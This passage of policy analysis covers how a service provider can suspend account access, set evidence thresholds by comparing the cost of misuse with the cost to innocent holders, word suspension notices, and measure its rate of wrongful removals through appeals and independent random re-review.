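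Suspending access protects systems as well as revoking it, as long as the suspension lasts until someone resolves the case. Full suspension may be unnecessary when the problem is an unreadable document. A NIST presentation suggests handling exceptions with limited or time-based access, which for an existing holder might mean two more weeks of access at the lowest tier.

Quick reviews can improve security because they make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the holder could do $200,000 of harm and an innocent holder would lose only $2,000, so suspending access before the review was worthwhile if the chance of misuse was above 1%. If an innocent holder instead loses $1,000 for each day of suspension, a 30-day review raises that threshold to 13%. The alert in the base-rate example, with a 3.8% chance of misuse, would justify suspension only if the provider could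 finish the review within about eight days.

Every notice should give one of a few standard reasons, such as an ineligible plan or region, an unreadable document, weak account security, the provider's own error or suspected misuse. Only suspected misuse requires much secrecy. Each notice should also include what evidence could change the decision and when the holder can expect an answer.

Providers should also publish how often they remove people by mistake. NIST recommends tracking failed identity checks, requests for redress and the time taken to resolve them, and requires identity services to publish the test results of their face-matching software. Counting only successful appeals would understate the mistakes, because some people give up and move to a competitor. If a provider removes 1,000 holders, 100 appeal and 40 win, at least 4% of the removals were wrong, but the other 900 may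 include many more mistakes. To estimate the true rate, the provider could have independent reviewers re-examine a random 200 of the 1,000 cases. If they found 20 mistakes, the rate would probably be between 6% and 14%. An attacker would learn almost nothing from that figure about how to pass the checks.
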